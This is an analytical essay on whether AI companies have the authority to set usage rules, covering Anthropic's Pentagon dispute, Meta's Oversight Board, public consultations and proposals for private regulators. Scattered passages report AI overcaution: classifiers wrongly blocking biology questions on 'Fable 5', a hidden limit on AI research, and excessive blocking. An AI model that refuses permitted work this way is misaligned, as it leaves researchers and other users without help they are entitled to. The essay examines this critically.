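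A critic from the opposite political direction reached a similar conclusion. In *I've been studying Big Tech for a long time*, Sylvain (2026), a law professor and former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, admired the refusal and thought Anthropic was right to sue, but was alarmed that "a military tech contractor's moral compass is our policy lodestar". A company that rules out mass surveillance today can allow it later, and voters can't remove Amodei if he allows it. Sylvain had watched enough firms change their minds when it became profitable.

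This objection concerns input legitimacy, which a costly signal doesn't establish. Anthropic can show that it believes in a rule by giving up revenue, but this doesn't show that anyone authorised it to make the rule. Customers rarely raise the objection over a ban on malware, because hardly anybody thinks a government should decide what a software firm sells to hackers. They have more reason to raise it when the rule concerns war or policing, which people generally expect elected officials to control.

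The government's claim to authority also has limits. Winning an election entitles an administration to decide how the army fights within the law, but the administration has no right to any particular company's labour unless Congress has provided for that. It also has no right to punish companies for disagreeing in public, which Lin found it had done. The people with most at stake had no part in the negotiations. Americans whom the Pentagon might watch are at least represented in Congress, but foreigners whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake have neither a US vote nor a contract with Anthropic.

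Sylvain argues that Congress should act, and that voters should replace members who won't. A law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would bind every supplier, including OpenAI, and make Anthropic's ban redundant. If Congress openly debated such surveillance and then approved it, Anthropic could still decline to take part, but it could no longer argue that it was filling a gap in the law.

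## Oversight boards and public consultation

Sylvain objected that nobody had authorised Anthropic to set moral limits for the military. A company can try to answer such objections by giving outsiders a say in its rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone furthest. Since 2020 it has let an outside Oversight Board overrule some of its decisions about what people may post. AI companies have mostly asked samples of the public how their models should behave, and then made the decisions themselves.

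### Who pays for Meta's board and chooses its members

Facebook (now Meta) announced its Oversight Board in 2018, amid anger over leaked personal data and hate speech in Myanmar. It set up a trust to separate the Board from the company. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) explains that the trustees review the Board's annual budget and formally appoint and remove its members.

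Facebook gave the Oversight Board's trust $130 million in 2019, and Meta later added $150 million. According to the Board, these contributions are irrevocable, so Meta can't punish an unwelcome ruling by taking its money back.

Meta can still decline to give more. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Meta had added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. Two years earlier, Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and at that rate $13 million lasts about five months. TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) relays a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had already cut the Board's funding that year and planned further cuts. The money already given protects members in any single case, but members who want the Board to survive past 2028 have some reason not to annoy Meta too much.

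Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta also picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other first members jointly with them. A committee of the Board has selected candidates since then. Users have no vote at any stage, unlike the members of FSC's three chambers.

### What the Board can order

A user who has exhausted Meta's appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision, and the Board chooses which cases to take. Its ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days but may reject them.

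For example, the Board ruled in September 2026 that Facebook had to take down deepfakes of two people, a councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner. It added nine recommendations to the ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The order covered only those deepfakes, and Meta decides what happens to similar ones.

Very few users ever get a ruling from Meta's Oversight Board, so the Board affects most users only through its recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports that the Board had issued a little over 200 decisions by July 2026. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules, or roughly 35,000 for each of those decisions.

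How often Meta follows the Oversight Board's recommendations depends on what counts as following them. The board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, states that Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos describe roughly the same share as adopted "either whole or in part". The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 74 percent of 317, including work in progress and work that Meta said it was doing anyway. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives the highest figure, 80 percent of 326, but this includes recommendations that Meta had only agreed to explore.

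Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations, of which Meta classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and 2 as needing no further updates. It includes only the recommendations Meta reported on in that half-year, so the share completed since 2021 could be higher.

Some of the changes were substantial. In 2024 Meta began telling users which policy a removed post had allegedly broken, which the Board had urged in several cases. It also stopped treating a common Iranian protest slogan, "down with Khamenei", as a death threat. The Board also examined cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts, which left some harmful posts up for days or longer. After the Board made 32 recommendations, Meta reported that it had cut by 96 percent the time needed to resolve 90 percent of the queued cases. But a whistleblower,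 not the Board, first revealed cross-check to the public.

Meta has also kept control of the larger decisions. It never published the data the Board wanted on how accurately it enforces its rule against incitement. In January 2025 it loosened its hate speech rules and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board criticised Meta that April for acting hastily and outside its regular procedure, but had no power to reverse the changes.

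### Strong procedure, weak authority

In *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance*, Haggart and Iglesias Keller assessed Facebook's Oversight Board before its first rulings. They distinguished input, throughput and output legitimacy, and rated the Board's claim to input legitimacy as weak. When Facebook consulted on the Board's design, 650 people from 88 countries attended workshops and 1,206 answered a questionnaire, together fewer than one in a million of its 2.5 billion users. More importantly, the consultation was about the Board and gave users no new part in writing the rules on posts.

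They thought the strongest claim to legitimacy of Facebook's Oversight Board was its procedure ("throughput" legitimacy), because it promised published decisions, reasons and review by people outside the company. They considered its output legitimacy, which depends on results, questionable because the Board could hear only a tiny fraction of disputes, might take 90 days over each, and had to apply values that Facebook had chosen.

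The record mostly supports the early critics of Meta's Oversight Board. They expected outsiders to take part only by appealing, but the Board has received more than 11,000 public comments, so they were too pessimistic about openness. The Board also draws on international human rights law, which Meta didn't write, although Meta still makes the rules.

Haggart and Iglesias Keller also repeat a warning from Schmidt's work on the European Union that a bad procedure can discredit a good decision, but people give little credit for a good procedure because they expect one. If that is right, the Board may have prevented some resentment without winning Meta much approval.

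Direct evidence on what users think is scarce. On the Board's recommendation, Meta let people avoid a penalty for a first minor offence by completing a short course. Meta surveyed people who had completed it and reported a positive response, but they were likely to be pleased because they had just escaped a penalty. The Board also hoped that other platforms would set up something similar or use its services, but by its own account none had done so in five years.

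### Asking a thousand people

Facebook tried giving its users a binding vote. Anthropic and OpenAI later consulted much smaller groups about the principles that guide their models and affect what those models refuse to do.

| | Facebook, 2012 | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 669,000 users | About 1,000 Americans | More than 1,000 people in many countries |
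| How they gave their views | A vote for or against new site policies | Proposing principles and voting on them | Ranking possible answers to sensitive requests and explaining why |
| What changed | Facebook adopted the policies, though 88 percent of voters opposed them | One principle in a later model's constitution | Some clarifications to the company's rules for its models |
| Who decided | Facebook, unless 30 percent of users voted | Anthropic | OpenAI |

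In 2012, Facebook users voted on a set of policies, one of which abolished such votes. The result would bind the company only if 300 million of its roughly one billion users voted, which was never likely.

Anthropic ran its experiment with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, using a website called Polis. Participants agreed or disagreed with short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. Polis then sorted them into groups that voted alike and looked for statements that every group supported. Leaving out a small correction for groups with few votes, it scores a statement with two groups as

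*C* = *p*₁ × *p*₂,

where each *p* is the share of one group that agreed. Suppose that one group has 900 people and the other 100. A statement that 90 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one support has 83 percent support overall but scores only 0.18. Another that 75 percent of each group supports scores 0.56. An ordinary vote would favour the first statement, while Polis favours the second.

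Anthropic turned the statements with the most public support into a constitution, a list of principles used in training, and trained a small model on it. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and was about as capable. Anthropic still did not replace its constitution with the public's, though it later used one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, for Claude 3.

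Scoring by consensus protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also tends to select principles that hardly anyone disputes, and the restrictions that cause trouble are the ones that divide people. For example, a statement that Claude should help penetration testers write exploits might appeal to security staff and alarm everyone else. The method would then drop the statement, and the company would have to settle the question without the public's help.

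OpenAI compared participants' rankings with those that followed from its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, to find where they disagreed. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI treated the differences as possible amendments, adopting some and rejecting others. For instance, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let models write political messages tailored to particular groups, and the company kept its restriction because it feared mass manipulation. OpenAI may well have been right, but the case shows how limited the participants' influence was.

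Anthropic's newer and much longer constitution, published in early 2026, did not give users more power. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel credits the company with writing down its values but points out that the 80-page document contains no appeals, remedies or outside review. Nossel, who sits on Meta's Oversight Board but was writing for herself, thinks a user whom Claude refuses should be able to learn why and whether a less restrictive answer was possible.

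More than 100 businesses helped Anthropic redesign its data storage in 2026, and they had more influence than any of these samples of the public.

### Does procedure change people's minds?

In 2022, Christina Pan and colleagues tested whether people's acceptance of a social media company's rulings depends on who makes them. They showed American Facebook users a series of decisions about posts, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then rated how legitimate the process was.

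People rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms. The researchers had reason to expect juries to do best, because a jury is independent of the company and represents its users. The finding is encouraging for Meta's Oversight Board, which is a panel of experts, but less so for companies that hope to win acceptance by consulting ordinary users.

Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. As an invented example, suppose people rate legitimacy from 1 to 7, starting at 3, and that agreeing with the decision adds 1.5 points while having an expert panel make it adds 0.5. Someone who disagrees with the panel would rate it 3.5, while someone who agrees with an algorithm would rate it 4.5. The panel raises everyone's rating a little, but not enough to make up for a decision they think is wrong.

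Agreement may explain somewhat less of perceived legitimacy than this suggests. The researchers could randomly assign the process but not people's opinions, so users who already trusted Facebook may have been more likely both to agree with a decision and to call it legitimate. Participants were also judging single decisions, mostly about other people's posts. They might feel a loyalty to an institution they have known for years that they wouldn't feel toward one described to them in a single line.

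Research on governments suggests the same. In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues brought together many experiments, some with invented scenarios and some with real decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they got the result they wanted had by far the strongest influence.

Another survey experiment from 2019, by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, gave more support to the idea that procedure matters. The researchers described international organisations to people in four countries and varied how the organisations made policy and how well they performed. Both affected people's confidence in the organisations. The two results are compatible, because Dellmuth and colleagues asked people to judge a distant institution, while many of the people in the other experiments had just won or lost something.

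An outside board would therefore probably improve an AI company's reputation more among onlookers than among the users the company blocks. A biologist who gets a fallback on every question wants an answer, and is unlikely to feel much better because a panel of professors approved the rule. None of these experiments tested AI restrictions, though, and blocked users might be more forgiving if a panel could get the rule changed.

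### Consultation without power

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, give several reasons to distrust company-run consultation. The company decides whom to invite, what to ask and which suggestions are practical, and it can leave out whatever might hurt its business. Commercial AI labs have tended to seek quick opinions on narrow questions after making the main decisions. A process that aims for consensus can make a disputed rule look settled because the people who object most did not take part. At worst, consultation becomes a "public relations vehicle", a phrase Cohen and Suzor take from a 1969 article on citizen participation.

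Most of these criticisms apply to the exercises in the table. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should restrict AI research or whether OpenAI should override a customer's choice of model. The exercises still have some value. OpenAI learned where its rules departed from what people wanted and published its reasons for keeping some of those rules, so critics can dispute its reasoning. The exercises do harm when a company presents the participants' advice as consent.

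Giving the public more power might not solve the problem, because it is unclear which public should have it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a private company has no political community that could authorise its rules. A parliament can claim to speak for a country's citizens, even those who voted against the government, but a thousand Americans can't claim to speak for Claude's users in India, or for people who never use Claude but might be harmed by a cyberattack.

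Abiri accepts that bodies like Meta's Oversight Board make decisions less arbitrary. In his view, they can justify how a company uses its power but not why it should have that power, and "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". People could still ask who put a company in charge even if it published every decision and heard every appeal.

Like Sylvain's objection, Abiri's argument is weak against a ban on malware. It becomes stronger as a model gets harder to do without, or when a few companies with similar rules in effect decide what everyone may use AI for.

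### Letting outsiders object

Cohen and Suzor's remedy is public contestability, meaning that groups outside a company can challenge its decisions and get a response. People can raise their own objections, including to rules the company thought were uncontroversial, whereas in a consultation they answer questions the company has chosen.

They set out three conditions. People need to be able to organise, because one blocked user has little money or expertise and may not know that thousands of others have the same problem. The people who make a rule must not also judge complaints about it. And critics need information that doesn't come from the company. For a safety classifier, this could mean that an association of security researchers collects wrongly blocked requests, an auditor measures the false positive rate, and an outside panel decides whether the rule has to change.

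Such a system would have suited the dispute over biology questions on Fable 5, where the users who suffered most were a small group with a shared complaint. Anthropic did loosen those blocks after about two months, so public pressure can work without a formal procedure. It works less well for people whose complaints don't interest journalists. A formal system also has drawbacks, since well-funded groups would use it most, and an attacker could pose as a frustrated researcher to learn a classifier's limits.

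Several members of Meta's Oversight Board want AI companies to set up a similar body. Yoshino and Lemos recommend one that has irrevocable funding, draws members from around the world for fixed terms, publishes its reasons and has some power to bind the company. They found Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board, innovative but opaque, and complained in July 2026 that its governing agreement was not public. In October the Oversight Board made the case directly to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board has said it is well placed to work with other companies, so it is partly recommending its own services.

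An article excerpted by The Living Library proposes an internal court instead, which would interpret a lab's ambiguous rules for its models and build up a kind of common law through its rulings. Those precedents would make it harder to read the same rule one way for a friend and another way for a rival, the weakness that M&M exploited in the boiler code, though the judges would still work for the company.

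### Private regulators with public permission

A state could supply the authority that a company lacks. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. He later criticised Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research.

Developers would choose whether to join a scheme in which a licensed body checked that they met a heightened standard of care. That standard might cover testing, monitoring for illicit requests and publishing information about risks. In return, developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. The government could license several bodies with different methods and would oversee them all.

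If a developer thinks it has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit over misuse, protection from that liability is worth about $100 million a year, and it should join if certification costs less. A certified developer that broke its promises could then lose something valuable, unlike most members of Responsible Care.

Ball prefers private bodies to a government agency because he expects AI to change faster than an agency could adapt. Private bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. They might also reduce excessive blocking, since a developer protected from lawsuits over misuse has less need for a wide safety margin.

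The scheme partly meets Abiri's objection, because elected politicians would create the system and could change it. Haggart and Iglesias Keller similarly argue that people can accept unelected courts and expert agencies as long as elected politicians back them.

Competition between the private bodies is the obvious weakness. Timber companies that found FSC too strict could get a certificate elsewhere, and AI developers would be tempted to do the same. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they depend on a government willing to withdraw a licence from a lenient body with powerful clients.

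The liability protection also limits the legal options of people harmed through a certified company's model. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the patients might no longer be able to sue the company, leaving only a claim against a criminal they may never find. They would have had no say in the agreement between the developer and its certifier, except through the legislators who allowed it.
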